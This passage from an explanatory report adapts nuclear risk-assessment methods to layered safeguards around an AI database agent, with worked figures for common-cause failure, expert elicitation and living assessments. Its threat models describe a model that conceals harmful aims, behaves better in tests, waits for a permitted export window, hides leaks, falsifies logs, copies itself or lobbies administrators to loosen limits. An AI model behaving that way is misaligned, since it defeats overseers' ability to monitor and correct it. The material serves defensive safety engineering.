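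In these situations analysts turn to structured expert elicitation, a procedure for obtaining probabilities from people in a way that others can check. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Research Needs and Activities* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the ways that nuclear analysts deal with uncertainty about physical processes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies a version called the IDEA protocol to AI. Experts answer privately, see each other's answers, discuss the reasons for their differences and answer privately again. The second private round lets people change their minds without defending a position in front of the group.

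Few experts could give a sensible estimate of γ, the shared-cause probability, if the company asked for it directly. The questions should break it into steps that each expert can picture, and each step should assume that the previous barriers have already failed:

- What is the probability that the agent's model has a harmful aim that it conceals in tests?
- If it does, how many of its next 100 harmful commands would get past the filter?
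- How many of those would the monitor also miss?
- How many of those would the reviewer approve?

Suppose an expert answers 2%, 50, 40 and 10. Ten of the 100 commands get past everything, so γ is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002, the value used earlier for the company. Because a concealed aim is a lasting property of the model, the company has a 98% chance of no harmful events from this cause and a 2% chance of about ten a year. γ alone gives only the average, 0.2 a year. Two experts who agree on γ can also disagree about every step, and would then recommend different defences.

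Each answer should be a range, since a single figure doesn't show how unsure the expert is. In the IDEA protocol, experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Thinking about the extremes first makes them less likely to settle on a number and add a token margin around it.

The company can test the experts' ranges by including questions whose answers it knows but the experts do not, such as how often two particular AI judges missed the same harmful action in joint tests. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain only 12 is overconfident, and the company could widen that expert's ranges or give the answers less weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model" of elicitation uses a formal score to set such weights.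 Good calibration on questions about AI judges is only weak evidence of good judgement about hidden aims, where nobody can check the answers.

Experts who have read the same papers and worked at the same laboratories may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption, so a company should choose experts from different backgrounds and ask for their reasons. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators because human experts are scarce. Language models would add little diversity if their errors overlap as much as those of the forecasting models that Spiro tested.

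### How much a disagreement about γ matters

Suppose three experts give the company best estimates of γ that are spaced a factor of ten apart, which would not be surprising for an event that nobody has observed. The company combines each estimate with its independent joint miss rate of 0.0001 and its 100 demands a year.

| Expert | γ | Joint miss rate | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
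| B | 0.002 | 0.0021 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.0201 | 2.0 |

The results differ by a factor of about 67. If the experts accepted expert B's γ but disagreed about whether the reviewer misses 1% or 4%, the result would range only from 0.205 to 0.22. Only expert A's estimate meets the company's target of 0.05 harmful events a year.

The company must also choose how to combine the estimates. The ordinary average of the three values is 0.0074, which gives about 0.75 harmful events a year. The geometric mean, which averages their orders of magnitude, is 0.002 and gives 0.21. If the company thinks each expert equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives the correct expected number of events. Much of that number comes from expert C's high estimate, which the geometric mean would obscure. The company should report each expert's result alongside the average, because a reader who sees only 0.75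 cannot tell that one expert thinks the system comfortably meets the target.

Operating experience can change the weights given to the experts. The chance of a year without a harmful event is about 97%, 81% or 13%, depending on which expert is right. After one such year, Bayes' rule moves the weights from a third each to about 51%, 42% and 7%, and the expected number of harmful events a year falls from 0.75 to about 0.24. This assumes that the company would notice a harmful event. A model that hides its aims might also hide what it has deleted or leaked, and then the company would see no harmful events whichever expert was right.

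## Working from consequences when probabilities are not credible

If neither experts nor experience can settle the value of γ, the company can still ask how bad the result could be if every barrier failed at once, and what would limit the harm. This consequence-based method starts from outcomes that must not happen and looks for something that would prevent them even if the barriers failed.

### What engineers mean by a consequence analysis

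Some analyses called consequence analyses still need probabilities. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels of nuclear PRA. Level 1 estimates how often accidents damage the reactor core, and Level 2 estimates how often those accidents release radioactivity. Level 3, often called a consequence analysis, estimates the harm a release does to people and land nearby, given the weather and any evacuation. It then combines that harm with the frequencies from the earlier levels, so an error in the frequency of a shared failure carries through to the result. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study for a site with two reactors. The company's equivalent would estimate how many customers a leak exposes to fraud, but would still need to know how often leaks happen.

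Design-basis analysis is older than PRA. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators in the 1950s had too little operating experience to estimate the probability of an accident, so they postulated accidents and used pessimistic assumptions to put an upper bound on the harm to the public. The NRC's *Design-basis accident* entry defines the term as an accident that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public.

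Likelihood affects which accidents go on the list of design-basis accidents, though it no longer matters once they are there. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses the term for accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. A designer who thinks no single fire could disable both safety trains will leave that fire out, as happened before Browns Ferry.

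Idaho National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy, avoids that judgement in consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method it developed to protect power grids, pipelines and similar systems from cyber sabotage. Its *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) tell the team to assume this attacker has every password, physical access, full knowledge of the equipment and enough money to use all of these. The team then ranks possible events by their impact and largely ignores the likelihood of an attack. This way of working from consequences suits a stack of AI barriers best, because an attacker with every password is an extreme case of a shared cause of failure.

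AI researchers do not appear to have adopted the term in any of these senses. Some write about a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the outcomes of a machine's possible actions and filters out the unacceptable ones. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) credits the idea to Winfield and colleagues. Such a component is another barrier, and it could share the agent's errors about what a command does. Touzet and colleagues, as summarised by Jackson and colleagues, come closer in substance. They recommend deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probabilities for other risks.

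### Assuming that every barrier has failed

CCE has four phases. The team chooses the events that the organisation could not bear, maps the systems behind each one, works out what an attacker would need to know and do, and looks for engineering changes that would make the event impossible. It chooses the events by scoring candidates from 0 to 5 on criteria such as duration, cost, danger to people and how widely the organisation has deployed the targeted technology. A utility that installs the same control device at every site would score badly on the last criterion, since one attack could reach all the sites and leave too few staff to repair them.

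Freeman and colleagues illustrate the last phase with a storage tank. A computer controls the pump that fills it, and overfilling would be a disaster. Engineers can add a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high, so an attacker who controls the computer cannot overfill the tank by that route. Freeman and colleagues call such a measure a protection. A measure that only helps staff detect, respond to or recover from an attack is a mitigation, and the team relies on mitigations when a protection is impossible or too costly.

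To adapt this to the database agent, the assessor replaces the attacker with a shared cause and assumes it has defeated the filter, the monitor and the reviewer together. For each outcome that must not happen, the assessor asks what would still limit the harm and whether the same cause could remove that limit too.

| Outcome that must not happen | What still limits it | What could remove the limit as well | Change that separates them |
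|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains the whole database | Restricted permissions: the agent's account can export only ten records a day | An administrator password that also controls the barriers | A different administrator and password for database permissions |
| The company loses its records for good | Physical separation: a backup on a disconnected drive | A backup program that the agent can edit | Staff who connect the drive, test each copy and keep older ones |
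| The agent runs up a bill the company cannot pay | A spending limit on cloud services | A settings page that the agent's account can reach | A prepaid account that someone else tops up |
| Smaller harms continue for weeks | Shutdown: staff cut off the agent's access | An alarm that depends on the AI monitor | An alarm based on the database's own count of deletions and exports |

The assessor should check each limit against all the coupling factors from the earlier search, since nobody knows which cause will occur. For example, if the database team sets permissions from the same safety policy as the filter's rules, the export limit may not apply to archived records. A limit on everything the account exports avoids this weakness. Separation also has to be real, unlike the internet isolation in the Hugging Face case, which depended on a software service.

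Staff may weaken a new limit when it gets in the way of their work. If the agent has to send 5,000 records to a new payment provider, they may raise the limit of ten a day and forget to lower it. Freeman and colleagues warn that design changes can introduce risk and recommend a cost-benefit analysis before making them. They also reintroduce likelihood at this stage, so a team that cannot make every change may start with the attacks that are easiest or that someone has already carried out elsewhere.

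### Working backwards from a tolerable frequency

The company can also choose the frequency of harm it will tolerate and calculate how good its barriers would have to be. Its earlier target was 0.05 harmful events a year of any size. For a leak of the whole database, suppose it will accept only 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. Without an export limit, any of the 100 harmful commands a year might cause such a leak, so the joint miss rate can be at most

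0.001 ÷ 100 = 0.00001 per demand

The shared-cause probability γ therefore cannot exceed 0.00001 either. The most optimistic of the three experts estimated it at 0.0002, which is 20 times that limit.

By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 joint tests without a miss to support a joint miss rate of 0.00001. Real use would take 3,000 years to produce that many harmful commands. The present barriers would also fail such a test, because even if γ were zero, their joint miss rate would be 0.0001, which would produce about 30 joint misses in 300,000 commands. And if the model behaves better in tests than in use, even a test without misses would be weak evidence of how the barriers perform in use. The company's remaining options are to reduce the number of demands on the barriers, cap the harm, or not deploy the model.

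Reducing demands enough would take a drastic change. If γ is 0.002, as the middle expert estimated, the joint miss rate is about 0.0021 and the company can tolerate about one harmful proposal every two years. Better training is unlikely to cut 100 a year to that level, but the company could let the agent export records only during one hour a month. If harmful proposals are spread evenly over time, about one every seven years would fall within that hour. This works for mistakes, but a model with a concealed aim could wait for the permitted hour.

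If exports are capped at ten records a day, the company would lose ten records on the first day of a joint failure and about 300 if nobody noticed for a month. The whole database could leak quickly only if the cap failed too. On the middle expert's estimate, the three barriers fail together 0.21 times a year, so the company can meet its target if the cap fails in no more than 1 in 210 of those cases. On the highest estimate, 2 a year, the cap can fail in no more than 1 in 2,000. If the company gives its barriers no credit, it needs a cap that fails no more than 1 time in 100,000, the same rate that it could not demonstrate for the barriers.

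By the rule of three, supporting the figure of 1 in 210 takes only about 630 tests without a failure. But a fixed permission will respond the same way every time, so 630 identical attempts are hardly better than one. Checking for situations in which the cap is not in force would give more useful evidence. Someone may have raised it, the agent may have access to a second account without a cap, or an intruder may have the database administrator's password. Unlike γ, these are specific conditions the company can look for and remove.

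If the company can neither cap the harm nor reduce the demands enough, the calculation does not justify deploying the agent. The company could openly reconsider the target, but it should not adopt a γ of 0.00001 just because that value would meet the target.

### Tolerable-risk limits in other industries

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two published targets of this kind from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers have to reduce risks between those two limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

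An American advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a similar pair of numbers in 1980, an upper limit and a lower goal. It also wanted a separate limit on how often a core melt leads to a large release of radioactivity. Its goal for core melts was 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, and it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events could cause several failures together. The company has the same reason to add an export limit as well as improve its barriers.

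The NRC later tied its goals to everyday risks. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The agency treats these numbers as goals, not limits, and has said it does not use them to decide individual licences.

People accept higher risks when they choose them knowingly. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) gives NASA's threshold for a crewed mission as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as the personal view of a staff member who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.

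Each of these limits is a maximum probability of a specified event over a given amount of exposure, such as an hour of flight or a year of operation. Nobody can verify the aviation limit by testing alone, since that would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Manufacturers have to rely on design analysis and records of how individual parts fail.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, at which the developer must add particular safeguards. One reason is that developers can test a model's abilities before release, whereas the probability of harm also depends on who tries to misuse the model and how well the targets defend themselves. MIRI's engineer adds that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models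 of their processes, while AI companies have benchmarks.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that this substitution makes it harder for developers to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be, because a capability threshold shows mainly that harm is possible and often neglects the surrounding circumstances. If the company used a threshold such as "the agent can export the whole database without help", it would reach the same conclusion whether the agent made 100 harmful proposals a year or one.

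Developers also often assess marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues note that the baseline varies and can be the developer's own previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, even though no single increase seemed alarming.

Laws may specify severity without a frequency. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's SB 53 covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer can use that definition to list outcomes that must not happen, but it sets no tolerable probability for them.

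### Objections to putting numbers on rare disasters

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have so many hidden interactions that small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, a property he called interactive complexity. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in the long run if such a system was also tightly coupled, meaning that it left people little time to intervene. Extra safety devices can increase the risk because they add interactions of their own. If Perrow is right, a PRA of such a system may omit the sequence that eventually causes the accident, and its total risk estimate will not show that anything is missing.

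In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to treating an accident as a chain of events because this leaves out the management decisions and weak oversight that make the events likely. An analyst who starts the Browns Ferry chain with the flame will not ask why the plant went on testing seals with candles after earlier fires. Leveson also points out that accidents can happen when every component works as designed but the components interact badly.

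Her objection is strongest against an event tree that multiplies separate miss rates. An assessor can add an organisational cause to a fault tree, as the company could with a deadline that affects several barriers. But someone has to think of the cause first, and its probability is likely to be a guess.

Even a well-structured model can give a misleading impression of accuracy. The company's estimate of 0.21 harmful events a year is given to two significant figures, but one expert would have put it at 0.03 and another at 2. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current AI risk models simply assume independence. The GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, cautioned the NRC against making PRA estimates the sole or primary basis for its decisions because there were so few data on actual accidents, though it thought the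 NRC was using the method reasonably.

The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) replies that every regulatory approach involves uncertainty from gaps in knowledge, which PRA often exposes but does not create. This seems right as far as it goes. The company's table of limits has gaps too, since someone has to think of the second account without a cap. Building a PRA at least requires analysts to write down their assumptions, and Jackson and colleagues think this makes a model worth building even before anyone puts numbers in it.

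Ranges partly address false precision. According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, modern PRAs also assess how confident the analysts are in their answers. But a range for γ covers only uncertainty about γ, so it does not answer Perrow's concern about sequences that nobody listed.

The best reply is that PRA can compare designs even if its totals are unreliable. An NRC report lists this among the method's strengths. The three experts disagree widely about the company's total risk, but on all their estimates, halving γ reduces it more than halving the reviewer's miss rate does. Even at the lowest estimate of γ, 0.0002, the reductions are about 33% and 17%, and the ranking would reverse only if γ were below 0.0001. Such comparisons need a common model, and Jackson and colleagues warn that results are hard to compare when groups model the same scenario with different structures. A ranking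 also does not show whether the better design is safe enough.

### Safety engineers on advanced AI

The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with Leveson's book, applies her approach to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Its author did some of this modelling at AISI in 2024. The essay treats every overseer, from a monitoring team to a regulator, as a controller that has to observe, understand, decide and act, and it looks for ways each of these abilities could fail. If an agent falsifies its logs, the company can no longer observe it. If the agent copies itself to other computers, staff may be unable to stop it.

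In this account, an AI system can act on any level of the oversight above it, including by influencing people or lobbying for weaker rules. Loss of control then builds up through a series of breaches, each making the next easier. This is a problem for the simple version of the consequence-based method, which assumes the limits stay where the company set them. An agent that cannot exceed its export limit might still persuade an administrator to raise it. The essay gives no probabilities, so it helps an assessor find weaknesses but not decide which matter most.

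MIRI's engineer does use probabilities, but very rough ones. Oil and gas companies place each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity, and the highest annual risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and bases its likelihood on the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, 5% to 10%. The essay compares this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Even 5% is more than 16,000 times that limit.

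The comparison is weaker than it looks, as the engineer partly concedes. The survey figure is a collection of opinions about a whole field over an unspecified period, while the industrial limits apply to particular hazards in a single year. The comparison also ignores the possible benefits of AI. But the engineer's conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because an estimate a thousand times lower would still exceed Compton's limit.

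The engineer also doubts that anyone could limit the damage from a hostile system much more capable than people. If so, there would be no counterpart to the float switch or the export limit, and the only protection left would be not to build the system. The essay says that mature industries do not begin operations unless they can guarantee safety to the required standard, and it favours an international agreement against building such systems until people know how to do so safely. Readers who think containment could work, or that such systems are far off, will not accept this step.

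The engineer's distinction between evident and hidden failures is also useful for much smaller systems. People notice an evident failure during normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car, but discover a hidden failure, like a flat spare, only when they need the part. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may turn evident failures into hidden ones. The company's export limit can also fail without anyone noticing, because it matters only when all three barriers have missed a problem, so staff should regularly try to exceed it.

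## Keeping the assessment current after deployment

The company's estimate of 0.21 harmful events a year applies to one version of the agent, one set of filter rules, one safety policy and one team of reviewers. Any of these could change within a week. If a vendor replaces the monitor's model, the fault trees still give the same number, which may now be wrong. Nuclear analysts keep the risk assessment up to date for as long as the plant runs, and call it a living PRA.

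### What makes an assessment living

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls PRA probabilistic safety assessment. Its *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) sets two conditions for a living assessment. Analysts must update it as necessary to match the plant's current design and operation, and they must document it so that a reader can trace each part of the model to plant information or, where there is none, to one of the analysts' assumptions.

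An assessment may need updating even if nothing at the plant has changed, because analysts may have learned something. The IAEA notes that some early assessments left out common-cause failures, an approach it no longer considers adequate. Similarly, a company that multiplied its miss rates together two years ago has reason to revise its model, because joint tests of AI judges have been published since then.

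The IAEA considers continuous updating impracticable, so its guidance has analysts sort each change as it arrives. If the change doesn't affect the risk model, they only log it. If the effect is too small to need an immediate update, they log it and include it in the next one, because small changes can add up. Otherwise they schedule an update at once. The guidance suggests that no change should wait more than a year for this sorting, and that analysts should audit the process and formally amend the risk model every three years. Those intervals suit pumps and valves, but a company whose vendor releases several AI models a year needs much shorter ones.

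The plant's own organisation remains responsible for the risk model's accuracy, even if contractors do most of the work. The IAEA's minimum is one dedicated engineer at the plant, who makes sure the analysts hear about every change. It also wants operating staff to help build and review the model, because otherwise they may dismiss it as a specialists' exercise unrelated to the real plant. For the database agent, the risk model's owner should work for the company that runs the agent, not for the AI model's vendor, and should see each change before it goes live. It would help if this person were not also responsible for launch dates.

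### Risk monitors and a filter that is off

A risk monitor calculates a plant's risk from the equipment that is working at that moment. Staff enter which pumps are out for repair or testing, daily if necessary, and use the result to decide, for example, whether another repair can start. The model itself changes only when the living PRA behind it changes, not when staff enter a pump's status.

The company could build a simple version for its agent. The table uses the miss rates of 10%, 5% and 2% and a shared-cause probability γ of 0.002.

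| Barriers out of service | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with γ = 0.002 | Harmful events a year with γ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.21 |
| Filter | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.30 |
| Monitor | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer | 0.0050 | 0.0070 | 0.70 |
| Filter and monitor | 0.0200 | 0.0220 | 2.2 |

Suppose staff switch off the filter because a faulty rule is blocking harmless work. Under independence the joint miss rate rises tenfold. With the shared cause included, it becomes

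0.002 + 0.998 × 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0030

which is an increase of about 43%. Both models agree on what the filter was contributing, about 0.0009 per demand, or 0.09 harmful events a year. They disagree about the risk that was there before.

This matters if the company limits relative increases in risk. A rule that stops the agent when estimated risk rises tenfold would stop it under the independence model but not under the common-cause model, even though the estimated risk is three times higher under the common-cause model. A limit on the absolute number of harmful events, such as the company's target of 0.05 a year, avoids this problem.

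The figure of 0.0030 is also a lower estimate because it assumes that γ stays at 0.002 when the filter is off, but γ covers only causes that defeat all three barriers. If, for another 0.1% of commands, one cause defeats the monitor and the reviewer but not the filter, the joint miss rate rises only to about 0.0022 with the filter running. With the filter off, no barrier stops those commands, and the rate is about 0.0040.

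Simplifications that don't distort a yearly total can also mislead a risk monitor. The IAEA gives the example of a reactor with three steam generators, where analysts commonly assign every tube rupture to one of them. The total frequency is right, but that generator appears three times as risky as it is and the others appear to carry no risk. If the company ran its agent at three offices and assigned all 100 demands to one, the risk monitor would exaggerate the effect of switching off that office's filter and show no effect from switching off the filters at the other two.

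### How close an event came to harm

Precursor analysis estimates how easily past events that caused no disaster could have caused one. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Its staff review operators' reports and inspection findings. If an event required the safety systems to act, such as a loss of power from the grid, they estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given whatever equipment had failed. If equipment was out of order but was not needed, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The usual threshold for a precursor is a probability, or an increase in probability, of one in a million.

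According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, only 262 of 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005 reached the precursor threshold. Three of them, including the Browns Ferry fire, had a core damage probability above one in ten.

Hunter (2025) describes a typical year in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts screened out 141 of them. Nine of the other 24 were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth that the operator had not reported. The number of precursors is a poor guide to risk, since two of the 74 found over the past decade, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74.

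The analysts also check whether other equipment was out of service at the same time, because two overlapping faults can matter far more than either alone. At the Watts Bar plant in May 2024, an operator mistakenly closed a valve on one cooling train while the other was down for planned maintenance. Both trains were unavailable until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later. The event was so short that it fell below the threshold, but the same mistake could have lasted much longer.

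For the company, the obvious precursor is a harmful command that the filter and the monitor both miss and the reviewer refuses. Under independence, such an event had a 2% chance of ending in harm, the reviewer's miss rate. With γ at 0.002, the filter and the monitor together miss about 0.0070 of harmful commands and all three barriers miss 0.0021, so the chance was

0.0021 ÷ 0.0070 ≈ 30%

The reviewer's refusal shows that the shared cause was absent this time. The 30% applies to events of this kind, and the company should use it when deciding how urgently to investigate. Even a command that only the filter misses had about a 2% chance of ending in harm, compared with 0.1% if the barriers failed independently.

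### What one miss implies about the other barriers

An event can also change the probability that a shared cause is present. Suppose an auditor sends a harmful command, with its effects disabled, straight to the reviewer's approval tool, and the reviewer approves it. Before the audit, the probability of the shared state was 0.2%. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a miss that comes from the shared state by the probability of a miss from any source:

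P(shared cause, given that the reviewer missed) = γ ÷ (γ + (1 − γ) × 0.02) = 0.002 ÷ 0.02196 ≈ 9%

In 100,000 such audits, 200 commands would fall in the shared state, and the reviewer would approve all of them. The reviewer would also approve 2% of the other 99,800, or 1,996. The shared state would therefore account for about 9% of the 2,196 approvals.

Most reviewer mistakes are therefore isolated. But a mistake raises the probability of a common-cause failure about 45-fold, and the company can quickly learn more by running the same command through the other barriers.

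| Result so far | Probability that the shared cause is present |
|---|---|
| No result | 0.2% |
| Reviewer misses | 9% |
| Filter misses the same command too | 50% |
| Monitor misses it as well | 95% |

If the filter or the monitor blocks the command, that rules out the shared state, but a cause that affects only some of the barriers remains possible. In ordinary use the reviewer sees only commands that the filter and the monitor have passed, so a harmful command that the reviewer approves there belongs in the last row from the start.

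The company should run these checks the same day. If the shared cause is lasting, such as a stolen password, every harmful command gets through until someone finds the cause. The agent proposes about two harmful commands a week, so at a 9% probability of such a cause, each week of delay adds about 0.17 expected harmful events, nearly as many as the model predicts for a normal year. Replaying the command on a separate test system could miss such a cause, so the check has to use the live barriers.

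### Changes that trigger an update

The table lists changes that should send the company back to its model. All but the switched-off barrier may alter γ.

| Change | What may be out of date | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent's or the monitor's model | Number of demands, monitor's miss rate, overlap between the two models | Repeat the joint test before the version goes live |
| Changed safety policy | All three miss rates | Test with cases that the data owner writes without consulting the policy |
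| New tool for the agent | List of ways to cause harm, and which barriers can see them | Redraw the event tree |
| Barrier switched off | Only the list of working barriers | Recalculate the same day and set a time limit |
| New supplier that serves two barriers | List of coupling factors | Repeat the search for shared causes |

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on a vendor's model, which the vendor may update without notice. Yang's test showed this when a different version of a judge answered than the one requested. Lee and colleagues add that prompts, tools and users' workflows shape a model's behaviour, so the log should also record any rewording of the monitor's instructions.

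A system that keeps learning in use has no version number to monitor for changes. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, recommends comparing such a system with its original state after each round of learning. This could take a lot of work, which is one reason to prefer barriers that stay fixed, such as the export limit.

To update the assessment, the company needs to record where every number came from. For the monitor's 5%, the record would include the date of the test, the commands, who labelled them, and the versions of the monitor and the policy. For γ, it would show that 0.002 is the middle of three expert estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and which model the experts had in mind. The IAEA recommends an index of the documents that each part of the model relies on. When the policy changes, the analyst can use the index to look up every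 number that depends on the policy. The log should include the changes that the owner judged harmless, since that judgement may be wrong.

### How updating goes wrong

Miss rates are easier to measure than dependence, so a company may keep revising the miss rates and leave γ unchanged. Suppose it replaces its monitor with one built on the agent's own model, and the new monitor misses 2.5% of harmful commands instead of 5%. If γ stays the same, the joint miss rate falls by about 2%. But if the shared model has raised γ to 0.004, the joint miss rate has nearly doubled, to about 0.0040.

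A harmful event is mainly evidence about γ, because all three barriers missed the command. The company would repeat the same mistake if it responded by raising the reviewer's miss rate from 2% to 3%, which would move the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.215 harmful events a year. If the company started with equal confidence in its three experts, one harmful event in the first year would change their weights to about 6%, 36% and 57%, with the most weight on the most pessimistic expert. The expected number of harmful events a year would rise from 0.75 to about 1.2.

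Changing every barrier on the same day can hide a flaw in the change. Staggering updates limits the spread of a flaw and leaves an unchanged barrier that can reveal it. If a bad rule change makes the filter miss 50% of harmful commands, the old monitor will block about 48 a year instead of 9.5, and someone should notice. If the monitor received the same bad change, its count might not change. An update that goes everywhere at once can also do great damage before anyone reacts. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, cite the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

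Companies also tend to read too much into a quiet period. A harmless year is evidence against the most pessimistic expert's estimate, but it barely distinguishes a γ of 0.002 from no shared cause, because its probability is about 81% in the first case and 99% in the second. The filter should block about 90 commands a year, so if harmful proposals arrive at a steady rate, the chance of a month without a block is about 1 in 1,800. A filter that has blocked nothing for a month has therefore probably stopped working, unless the agent has changed.

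Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption. As Barrett and colleagues describe the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the developer assumes that models it builds before the next regular test are below it too. The reviewers object that developers are trying to increase some of these capabilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because they make products more useful. They want developers to state how long a safety argument is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

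### Dynamic safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. If the case relies on a risk assessment, it goes out of date when the assessment does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) listed when and how to update safety cases after deployment as an open research question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still finds that the literature on safety cases for AI alignment does not cover upkeep, and repeats an older engineering complaint about "safety case shelf-ware".

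One proposal is the dynamic safety case. Lee and colleagues describe a version by Cârlan and colleagues that ties claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and partly automates revising the argument when the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for cyber risks. Valiaveedu notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also pairs a safety case with such indicators. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies the parts of a case that a change affects and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first.

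These methods would work well for the claim that the monitor misses at most 5% of harmful commands, because the company can send it disarmed commands every week and count the misses. They would work badly for the claim that γ is at most 0.002, because the shared state is so rare. A dynamic safety case could therefore automate the first mistake described above by combining fresh miss rates with an old γ. The company could reduce this danger by sending its weekly commands through all the barriers and using the number of joint misses as an indicator. It could also make the claim about γ expire whenever one of the changes in the table occurs.

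Little has been published about practice outside the laboratories. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a programme that monitors medical imaging AI at several healthcare facilities after deployment. It also covers work that links monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation.

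### Recurring reports from AI developers

Anthropic has gone some way towards a recurring assessment. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. According to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company has committed to publishing them every three to six months, covering capabilities, threat scenarios and mitigations. That list does not include dependence between safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses the first report.

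Outside checks on Anthropic's assessments are partly documented too. Barrett and colleagues cite two METR reviews of the company's reports on sabotage risk, one from October 2025 and one from March 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This does not guarantee that a review will happen. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

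OpenAI's commitments look more like the IAEA's scheme, with both triggers and a maximum interval. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, responds to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The triggers that Blockport lists do not include staff switching off a safeguard or two safeguards sharing a supplier. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the EU code asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

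Frequent updates also strain outside review. Barrett and colleagues needed six people and about four person-months of work, spread over three months, to produce one round of comments on a single safety case. At that pace, a developer that reports every three months would receive the comments on one report as it published the next.

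## Checking a published AI risk assessment

Most readers of a published AI risk assessment cannot repeat its tests, but they can check how it combines its numbers. They can look at which barriers it lists, whether it multiplies their miss rates, and which probabilities assume that earlier steps have already happened. They can also check where the numbers come from and how far the result would move if one cause defeated several barriers. The answers differ a great deal between a general framework for AI risk assessment, a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a preprint that estimates the chance of losing control of AI.

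### The PRA for AI framework

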